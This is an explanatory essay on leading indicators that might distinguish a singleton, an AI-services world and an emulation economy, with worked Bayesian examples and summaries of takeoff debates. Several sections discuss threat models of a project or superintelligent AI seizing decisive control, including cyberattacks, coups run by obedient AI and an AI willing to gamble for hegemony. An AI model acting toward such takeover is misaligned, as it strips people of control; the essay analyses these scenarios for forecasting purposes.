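# Leading indicators that could tell singleton, AI-services and emulation-economy futures apart

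## Three possible futures and what makes a signal informative

Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when very capable systems will arrive and what kind of world would follow. Three long-standing pictures are a single decision-maker above everyone else, many AI services that each do a limited job, and an economy run by copies of human minds. Their best-known authors are, respectively, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the engineer K. Eric Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson. Leading indicators could help show which of these futures the world is heading for. A leading indicator is something observable before an outcome that should change our estimate of how likely the outcome is. There are fewer good ones than the amount of daily AI news might suggest.

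*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that had spread to everyone and enforced itself. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

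Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a set of services. Each system delivers a bounded result for a particular task, and together the systems come to cover nearly all tasks, including developing new services. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. AI agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Drexler counts them as one class of product among others, so their appearance alone is not evidence against his model.

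In an emulation economy, copied human minds running on computers do most of the work. An emulation, or em, is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain. A chatbot that imitates someone's writing style, however accurately, is not an emulation because it reproduces only outward behaviour.

Much of the current evidence concerns a small part of the AI industry. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, and compute means the chips and processing capacity used to train and run them. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, which makes it harder for a single company to keep a capability to itself.

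### Three axes, and room for overlap

These pictures are answers to different questions. Bostrom's definition concerns who decides at the top. Drexler's model concerns whether people organise AI capability into many bounded products or a few broad systems. The emulation economy concerns what kind of mind does the work. Answering one question leaves the others largely open. The last row of the table describes a world that fits none of the three pictures, where a few rival general AIs coexist, none of them dominant or a copy of a human brain.

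| Future | Who decides at the top | How capability is organised | What kind of mind does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One agency | Open | Open |
| AI services | Open | Many bounded services | Engineered AI |
| Emulation economy | Open | Whole human minds, in many copies | Copied human brains |
| Rival general AIs | Several agencies | A few broad systems | Engineered AI |

Bostrom's examples of a singleton show that the three futures can overlap. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine at the top might only enforce a few background conditions, and its subjects might hardly notice it in daily life. A busy market of competing AI services could exist under such a singleton, and counting firms or products would not reveal whether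 the singleton existed. Another example, the "transcending upload", would be both an emulation and a singleton. It is a biological mind that someone has moved to a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, and that then achieves world domination.

The futures can also follow one another. According to Drexler, strongly self-modifying agents would probably emerge, if at all, in a world that already had superintelligent-level services, and those services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Finding bounded services throughout the market in a given year therefore wouldn't rule out a singleton twenty years later.

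We need to know which dimension of the future a signal bears on before deciding how much weight to give it. For example, the observation that AI systems are becoming more general bears directly on how capability is organised. It is evidence for a singleton only if we also assume that the owner of the most general system could outpace everyone else, and the evidence can be no stronger than that assumption. The same observation fits a world of rival general AIs equally well.

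### How far one observation should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio, the standard tool here, measures how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to update the estimate for each future. It multiplies each starting estimate by the probability of the observation under that future, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the updated estimates add up to 100%.

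To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that exactly one of the three futures will happen and that an observer initially gives each a probability of one third. This example uses invented probabilities for two developments the observer might see over the next five years. The probability that spending on AI keeps growing fast is 0.8 under a singleton, 0.6 under AI services and 0.5 under an emulation economy. The probability that a few general systems displace most specialised AI products is 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively.

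| | Singleton | AI services | Emulation economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After fast spending growth | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| After spending growth fails to appear | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| After general systems displace specialised ones | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After displacement fails to appear | 24% | 38% | 38% |

How well an observation fits one future matters much less than how badly it fits the others. Fast spending growth is expected on the way to a singleton, but it is a poor signal of one because it is nearly as probable on the way to the other two futures, with likelihood ratios of only 1.3 and 1.6. Displacement is unlikely even if a singleton is coming, but it is eight times less likely otherwise, so observing it would raise the estimated probability of a singleton to 80%.

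Even the strong result depends on where the observer started. A person who had given the singleton 5% and split the rest equally would end at about 30%. The result also depends on the list of futures, because an incomplete list inflates the probability of whichever listed future fits the evidence best. If rival general AIs were added as a fourth possibility, with each future starting at 25% and displacement as probable under rival AIs as under a singleton, those two futures would each end at 44%.

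As the table shows, a signal's failure to appear is also evidence, though usually weaker evidence than its appearance. This matters for slow technologies, where little happens for years and observers are tempted to record no evidence.

The likelihood ratio ignores the probability that the event will happen. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) repeats this warning from earlier forecasting research. A sign that appears in one of a thousand possible histories may be decisive when it comes and still not be worth an analyst's time to watch for. The value of information accounts for this by measuring how much learning whether an event occurs would reduce uncertainty on average. Three equally likely futures represent 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether spending grows fast removes about 0.05 bits on average, and learning whether displacement occurs removes about 0.14. If displacement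 were a hundred times rarer under every future, its likelihood ratio would still be eight, but the expected gain would drop to about 0.001 bits. An analyst therefore needs the value of information to decide what to watch, but only the likelihood ratio once the event has happened.

### Where the probabilities come from

Invented numbers are enough for an illustration, but for real signals somebody has to judge the probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to collect such judgements systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accurate short-term prediction. Interviewees named events that were reasonably likely to happen and would substantially change their estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.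 A conditional tree is a chain of such events, each with its probability and its effect on the final estimate.

The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and cut the list with a round of quick guesses. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the extinction risk at 0.25%, then judged the surviving questions at length. Eleven experts, whose average was 16.8%, each judged a random few. For each question a respondent gave the probability of the event, written P(c), and the probability of extinction if the event happened, P(U|c). The respondent had already given an overall probability of extinction, P(U), and the probability if the event did not happen follows from the other three. The score is

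VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U|c), P(U)] + (1 − P(c)) × KL[P(U|not c), P(U)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability lies from an old one. For a new probability p′ and an old one p,

KL[p′, p] = p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

A respondent who starts out nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove, so the team divided each score by the highest score possible for that respondent. The result is the share of the respondent's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

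For example, one respondent, a superforecaster, put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting a substantial share of some country's people out of their money, the vote, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The extinction estimate would rise to 10% if this happened and fall to about 0.05% if it did not. With these figures, the formula gives roughly 0.0029 bits, or 25% of the maximum possible 0.0114.

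That single answer explains much of the ranking. The lock-out event ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups, averaging 3.55% of the maximum among superforecasters and 1.26% among experts. Without that one answer, the superforecasters' average was about 0.5%. Across all dates, superforecasters gave their highest score, 6.34%, to a scenario in which AI systems kill more than a million people and the world responds ineffectually. One person's strong opinion raised that average too. Experts gave their highest score, 14.71%, to a scenario in which no AI system by 2070 is both highly capable and, by several indicators, aligned (it reliably does what its makers intend). Superforecasters gave that question 0.37%.

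What should a reader take from this? The method does seem to produce better questions than the usual ones. For 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms, a difference with a p-value of 0.025. The order within the list deserves much less trust. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. When McCaslin and colleagues compared the superforecasters' quick guesses on the 2030 questions with their longer judgements two months later, the correlation was 0.03, which is to say none. A question about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years scored zero with every respondent in the quick round and came second in the long one. (Judgements on the questions for 2050 and later were far steadier.)

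People who disagree about the outcome also disagree about what would count as evidence. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a separate project at the institute, in which sceptics and worried experts looked for the questions that divided them. The two groups had fairly distinct lists of most informative questions, with the worried group's concerning alignment and research on it, and the sceptics' concerning lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm by AI. A signal that would persuade only people who are already half convinced has limited use in public argument, even if it scores highly.

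These rankings do not carry over directly to the choice between a singleton, AI services and an emulation economy, because the scores measure relevance to extinction. Some of the questions are close to this subject. Whether brain emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence scored 0.23% among superforecasters. A race in AI with no dominant winner scored 0.26%, and large-scale autonomous purchasing by AI systems scored 0.02%, the lowest of the 13 in the main survey. Yet an observer would learn a great deal from a yes on brain emulation about what kind of mind will do the work. How informative a signal is depends on the question it is used to answer, so signals need a new ranking for the three axes.

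### Canaries

Conditional trees record what would change people's minds. They don't have to show how an event would lead to the outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees for causes. Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) describes a method that begins with causes. Experts first list the milestones on the way to an event of concern. They then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that every route to a later milestone must pass through. These are the canaries, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

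Organisers get better answers by asking machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day than by asking for milestones on the road to human-level AI, because the researchers can draw on experience instead of speculating. The organisers can then turn each limitation into a milestone. In a trial of the method, Cremer and Whittlestone took limitations from interviews with 25 experts and arrived at three candidate canaries for AI at the level of an average human adult. These were the ability to build abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine, flexible memory, and the ability to posit things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intention. However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph by themselves and present it as an illustration.

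Canaries are limited as a way to tell futures apart because they measure distance to a single event chosen in advance. Progress on flexible memory, for example, would bring both a unified general AI and a range of bounded services closer, so it barely helps distinguish them. Bottlenecks, the milestones an outcome cannot happen without, are more useful. If such a milestone is still missing close to a given date, that is nearly conclusive evidence against the outcome by that date, although reaching the milestone may mean little. An emulation economy is the obvious candidate, since nobody can run a copy of a human brain before somebody has recorded one in enough detail.

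Dai and colleagues tested whether AI systems could pick the signals, using eight language models and 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities. For each question, a model proposed one intermediate event that should resolve within a 30-day window, and was scored on how much the market price moved around the time that event resolved. More capable models proposed better events, with a correlation of 0.90 between this score and general capability. But a baseline that used random timing came close to matching the three best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the weaker models did not measurably beat it. Stronger models may well do better, but for now the result is a reason for caution, because events that sound relevant to a question often barely move its market price.

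### Five tests for a signal

A useful signal distinguishes between the three futures, appears early, can be measured, is hard for interested parties to fake, and adds information that other signals don't provide.

Separation matters most, and it has to hold up under error, because the probabilities are guesses and experts have recently guessed badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on a survey from the end of 2025, reports that AI results on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 in each probability could remove the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 for spending growth. Errors of the same size could narrow 0.4 against 0.05 only to 0.3 against 0.15, which still favours the singleton by two to one.

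Some signals come earlier than others. A treaty that set up a world authority with the power to enforce its decisions would separate the futures perfectly, but only on the day one of them arrived. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that their canaries depend on a delay between a milestone and its consequences, and that in some cases progress after the milestone could be very rapid. How often indicators are measured matters for the same reason. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

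Measuring an indicator requires setting a threshold beforehand. Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for revising a plan, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, but people would still argue over what counts as "substantially". An interviewee for the conditional-trees project described an arms race in which no actor is clearly dominant, and the question writers offered two checkable versions of this. The commercial version requires that private investment in AI reach 0.5% of world output in 2030, and that the market value of the second-largest technology company be no more than 30% below that of the largest. Anyone can look up these figures, but a technology company's market value also reflects phones, advertising and interest rates, so the market-value condition could hold even if one lab were far ahead in AI.

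A signal can be faked without fraud. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with most systems scoring near the top, and that they degrade as test questions leak into training data and developers work to raise their scores. Companies can also sell a bundle of specialised components under one name and call it a general system. Suppose that whenever general systems have not really displaced specialised ones, marketing makes it look as if they have three times in ten. For an observer who cannot tell the difference, the probability of seeing apparent displacement is then 0.58 under a singleton and about 0.34 under each of the other futures. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 1.7, and the estimated probability of a singleton after the announcement is 46% instead of 80%. Expensive signals, such as completed data centres, are harder to fake than announcements.

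Counting the same evidence twice is the easiest fault to overlook, because agreement between sources feels like confirmation. If an analyst records the displacement of specialised products once from sales figures and again from a survey of the same customers, and treats the two as independent, the estimated probability of a singleton rises to 97%. The second reading adds almost no information, so the estimate should stay close to 80%. Independent evidence does accumulate, and three unrelated signals, each as weak as spending growth, would together raise the probability of a singleton to 60%. That is the sound part of the advice from Sarma and colleagues to combine several imperfect signals instead of waiting for a definitive one.

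McCaslin and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to build a full tree from four of their most informative questions. Scores for single questions were not enough, because one event can make another more likely or less informative. So they asked the superforecasters to judge all sixteen combinations of yes and no, and seven of them did. If all four events happened, the group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise 10.7-fold; if none did, it would fall to about 0.3 of its starting value. Each further question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would require 1,024 judgements from every respondent. For a longer list, it is more practical to group signals that share a cause, such as a lab's revenue and its spending on compute, and count each group once.

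## The case for a singleton and what it predicts

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not, and his case starts with history. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and many states now belong to regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend towards larger units continues, it will end with a single unit. This is thin support for a forecast, because a world of two or three great blocs would fit the trend just as well. The hypothesis also gives no date by which it could fail, only "eventually".

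Technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI to help a central authority find and stop challengers, perhaps forever. Cryptography would work against any singleton that relied on strong central control, especially as more of life and business moves online. Demand for a singleton might grow because a world of independent powers may be unable to solve problems such as dangerous arms races. A catastrophe could speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The early signs of a singleton formed to solve such problems would appear in treaties rather than in the AI industry.

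The AI industry matters for a different route to a singleton, in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

### From a lead to control

Bostrom developed this route in *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to KatjaGrace's summary of the argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The outcome therefore depends on how far an AI project could get in that time.

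The process begins when AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed it up. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, the leading company concentrates on this kind of AI while its competitors are three to nine months behind. Better systems then speed up the research further, and the leader improves faster than rivals can copy its advances. Bostrom writes that a second project could start improving rapidly while the first was still doing so, and yet be far behind when the first reached superintelligence.

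Finally, the leader has to turn its ability into control before its rivals catch up. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to do this than a human group. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for a few years after 1945 but did not use it to take over the world. One participant in the online discussion of the book suggested that people would probably decline a gamble with even odds of hegemony or destruction, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

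This last step is easy to overlook. KatjaGrace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity in total without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different people control the copies and use them for different ends, as usually happens with new technology.

### Two projects six months apart

Suppose project A is always six months ahead of project B, and neither learns from the other. A project's ability could mean the amount of research it can do in a month, and A's ability starts at 1. With constant growth, ability doubles every twelve months. With accelerating growth, the first doubling also takes twelve months, but each later one takes half as long as the one before.

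| Month | A, constant | B, constant | A ÷ B | A, accelerating | B, accelerating | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 23.25 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 32 | 3.6 | 9 |

In month t of the accelerating case, A's ability is 24/(24 − t) and B's is 24/(30 − t), so the ratio between them is 1 + 6/(24 − t). B is exactly six months behind in every row, but the amount a project can achieve in six months changes.

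On paper, A's ability becomes infinite in month 24, but real growth would reach some limit first. If the limit were 32, A would reach it in month 23.25 and B in month 29.25, when the two would be equal again. Acceleration therefore gives A a large lead for a few months, and A must secure control in that time. A could also be nine times as able as B and still be far less able than the rest of the world combined.

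### Growth in one project or across the economy

The example leaves out copying, which was central to a 2008 argument between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement). Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in UberTool, a company that would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood that computer tools could improve one another and led a skilled team that worked on that principle, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because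 useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The margin grows when earlier wins help a competitor win again (cumulative advantage), or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. The two largely agreed on what to look for but disagreed about what we would find in AI.

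Events since then have favoured each of them on different points. Hanson had admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, sides with Yudkowsky here because modern language models work without Cyc's knowledge. The scoring favours Hanson on whether AI systems can share what they have learned. Developers routinely reuse one model's internal encodings for new tasks, and can merge two related image generators by averaging their parameters. A reader replied that averaging seems to work only for image generators of that type. Averaging also requires access to both models, which a secretive leader would not give.

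Hanson's view is compatible with extremely fast growth. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects that the world economy will probably go through a roughly decade-long transition within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months or faster. On this account, growth has been steady so far because each innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. Rapid growth would therefore point to a singleton only if it happened mainly inside one project.

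Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a dissenting contribution for KatjaGrace, estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project that spent $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase, which is one reason to watch who owns the compute. A reader objected that the project would only have to overpower the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's without serious consequences.

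A more basic objection is that the acceleration itself lacks support. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff (a rapid climb to superintelligence) is circular, because each of his arguments matters only if some key part of the climb is already fast. One, for example, begins with an AI that has a rapidly improving subsystem. The two-project example also assumes acceleration, showing what it would do to a lead but giving no reason to expect it.

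### Can a slow takeoff be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a leader might not need a sudden jump to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo considered a "soft" takeoff, which would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough for such an advantage. In a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common. The leader could preserve its lead by hoarding ideas, attracting talent and lobbying for rules that slow competitors down.

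Kokotajlo then found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). The argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true in the table, where neither project shares anything. Suppose instead that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research. Its lead in ideas still grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. If a lab's private ideas are worth six months at today's pace and everyone then progresses ten times faster, the same ideas are worth about 18 days.

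Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He thought a company could probably still do it if it did about 30% of the world's strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take over the government through lobbying, activism and some underhanded tactics.

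Given this correction, the leader's share of all progress is a better indicator than the length of its lead, because a leader that depends on public research loses its lead as that research speeds up.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson considers whether a leader could win through economic growth alone. Davidson starts after artificial general intelligence (AGI), when machines can do both mental and physical work. Output can then pay for more machine workers, who produce more output. In the simplest model, a country's output after t years is

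Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant that all countries share. This is the same type of curve as in the accelerating case above. Because growth speeds up as output rises, the largest economy grows fastest and eventually produces nearly everything.

Trade complicates the model, because countries that trade freely grow as one unit. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

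Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to places that already have factories and workers, so German factories, for example, would soon be building the new robots. Stopping this would require a large, coordinated effort against the companies' commercial interests. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made such an effort. The most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Even then, the followers would catch up once technology reached its limits, unless the leader had meanwhile claimed resources in space, where nearly all the sun's energy goes.

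Forethought describes how a single company could come to own more than the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that could copy themselves once a month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Davidson expects physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI, and the company might have less than a year before a competitor caught up. Davidson thought success plausible but unlikely, and later raised the odds somewhat, reasoning that the calculation should start from the more powerful AI that would exist after a burst of self-improvement.

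Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about copying in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Kokotajlo said that engineers who take a foreign product apart still work at human speed, so if the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, their copy would be obsolete before it was ready. Davidson, who was imagining capable AI in every country, asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo was imagining that only one country would have superintelligence for some crucial months. Davidson granted that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. But Davidson noted that a supplier with a near-monopoly, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months to deal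 with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent systems would find a way around such a supplier.

A small group that could seize a state might not have to outgrow anyone. Forethought describes a coup after which obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy, so the plotters need far fewer willing people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* (2026) similarly warns that labs with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to take power. Both sources describe what might be possible, without frequencies from which to estimate a probability. Kokotajlo does not treat a race for supremacy as inevitable, and in a 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to be highly transparent about AI research. Such openness would remove much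 of the secrecy that a long lead depends on.

### What we should see beforehand

If one project is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, four things should happen first. The sceptic in the table accepts that AI will become very powerful but, like Hanson and Christiano, expects the gains to spread through the economy.

| Observation | Would a sceptic expect it too? | What a sceptic would find harder to explain |
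|---|---|---|
| The capability gap widens | Yes, if progress speeds up for everyone | The runner-up needs as many months as before to catch up, although progress is much faster |
| Labs keep strong models internal | Yes, for short periods | The leader gives up large sales for a long time so that it can use its best model for research |
| Compute gathers in one project | Only in part, with several large owners | One project holds most of the world's AI compute |
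| Rivals drop out | Yes, among new and small firms | The second- and third-placed projects give up |

The first row follows from Kokotajlo's correction. In the accelerating example, the ability gap grows from 1.5 to 9 while the time gap stays the same, so a widening ability gap on its own shows only that progress is speeding up. If ideas spread easily, the time gap should shrink as progress accelerates. A time gap that stayed at six months while progress became ten times faster would count strongly against the sceptic.

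A lab may hold back a model for months because it is still testing the model, lacks the chips to serve customers, or fears that competitors will learn from the model's outputs. Over longer periods, the commercial pressure is to sell, since a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. A company that resisted this pressure would be behaving like UberTool, but outsiders would find that hard to confirm because the most important evidence would be inside the company.

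Large fixed costs lead to concentration in many industries, so it is no surprise if a few firms own most of the compute and weaker ones leave the market. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) forecasts the progress of six new AI ventures, three of which are not on course to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. A sceptic of the singleton case can accept that forecast, because three or four established labs could keep out newcomers and still compete with each other indefinitely, with none gaining control.

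The clearest signals may also come late. Twelve months into the two-project example, the leader is 1.5 times as able as its rival if growth is accelerating and 1.4 times if it is constant. No current test could reliably detect that difference. Someone who checked once a year would see nothing unusual at month 12 and then, with the limit of 32, an eightfold gap at month 24.

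## The case for AI services and what it predicts

The AI route to a singleton depends on one project pulling ahead as AI speeds up AI research. Drexler accepts the speed-up and that it could lead to superintelligence, but he disputes the common assumption that the speed-up requires a machine that redesigns itself.

The argument starts from the fact that people make AI through research and development. If AI keeps advancing, people will be able to automate human tasks a few at a time, including the parts of AI research that still need people. In 2019 programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, although humans still chose what they searched through. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as writing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. A better tool for one job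 can speed up the others, so the whole process can accelerate even if no tool changes itself.

Drexler calls the automation of AI research a leading indicator of faster progress. But this automation is weak evidence about which future is coming, because Bostrom's route to a singleton starts with it too.

In the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers could use the earlier ability to make ordinary products, and Drexler sees no compelling reason for them to confine it to a single opaque agent.

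People learn by doing their jobs, but AI developers can separate learning from doing. A translation program might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but its task ends with the translation, and each released version can stay fixed until the developers replace it. Self-driving cars send their experience to a central developer, which trains one improved driver and copies it to all of them. A developer with 100,000 cars on the road gathers experience a hundred times faster than one with 1,000. Drexler uses this example to show that AI systems need not learn as individuals do. It is also a reason to expect few suppliers, since the largest fleet learns fastest.

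### Covering every task

Drexler argues that a set of limited services need not leave gaps that only a general mind could fill. He points first to companies, which do things no individual could by dividing work among specialists in, say, organic chemistry, finance and customer relations. Work can also be divided among specialists inside a single AI system. In one translation network from 2017, a managing component learned to send fragments of each sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, and the experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them roles.

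To explain how separate services could work together, Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a patch of this space like a tile on a floor. A developer could put the idea into practice by representing every task and every service as a list of numbers, called a vector, and sending each task to the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. A common measure is

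similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

where t is the task's vector, s is the service's vector, and the dot product on top is divided by their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. If no existing service is close enough, the task goes to a slower service whose job is to build new services.

Drexler concludes that an all-purpose agent would add little. "Comprehensive" here means the same as "general", so by definition the services together can do anything useful such an agent could. Building everything into one self-modifying system would only make it harder to develop, test and check against competitors. But the definition guarantees only that services can match the agent's range, not its speed or price. Drexler also offers the model partly as advice on developing AI safely, and thinks somebody will probably build all-purpose agents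 anyway unless others actively prevent it.

### What Drexler revised in 2023

Language models changed AI soon after the report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and judged that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's assessment in 2023 | What remains |
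|---|---|---|
| Many tools, and no self-modifying agent, will speed up AI research | Language models were producing training data and feedback for other models, but runaway improvement had not begun | The claim survives |
| AI can learn without acting and act without learning | Models had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no action in it | The claim is stronger |
| Specialised systems will supply specialised services | One general technology supplied translation, conversation, coding and medical answers | Specialised uses survive, but separate technologies are optional |
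| A single general system is harder to build than a set of services | Language models put broad abilities into one system | The claim is much weaker |
| All-purpose agents add little value | They still seemed unnecessary, but were easier to reach than he had thought, and people would probably build them | The value claim survives, but the obstacle to building them has shrunk |
| A set of services need not behave like one agent | This was true in principle, but a model that can imitate people can also act out a dangerous character | The claim survives, with less comfort |
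| Broad systems coordinate narrower ones | Single models had diverse abilities, while practical products increasingly combined models and tools | The claim survives for products |

The most important revision is in the third row, where Drexler's new principle is "Generality facilitates specialization". A developer can fit a general model to a narrow job with some extra training, or just with written instructions, which is much easier than building a specialised system from nothing. The prediction that customers will use AI for bounded tasks can therefore still hold. But a thousand specialised products could all run on one company's model, so many kinds of service no longer suggest many suppliers, as they did in the original picture.

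The revision makes the futures harder to tell apart from outside. Drexler expected the services that deal directly with people to interpret what they want, coordinate other models and come to work much like a helpful general agent. A customer would then see one assistant whether a single system or many did the work, and an observer would have to look behind it to find out which.

### Would one agent win the competition?

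The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson (2019) quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, agreed that comprehensive services would come first, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on deep learning's record in vision and language, where training one network to do a whole job had worked better than joining separate parts that people had designed. Another critic quoted there added that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that services which need the same abilities would be more efficient as one system. This critic also thought that insisting on connections people can understand would put services at a disadvantage.

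Drexler's report had tried to answer the point about training by arguing that a network trained on a whole job is still trained for that job, and that general ability covers many jobs with different aims. Language models weakened this answer because one broad course of training gave them many abilities at once. Shah's forecast has done better than Drexler's on this point, but that doesn't mean the winning product must pursue goals of its own.

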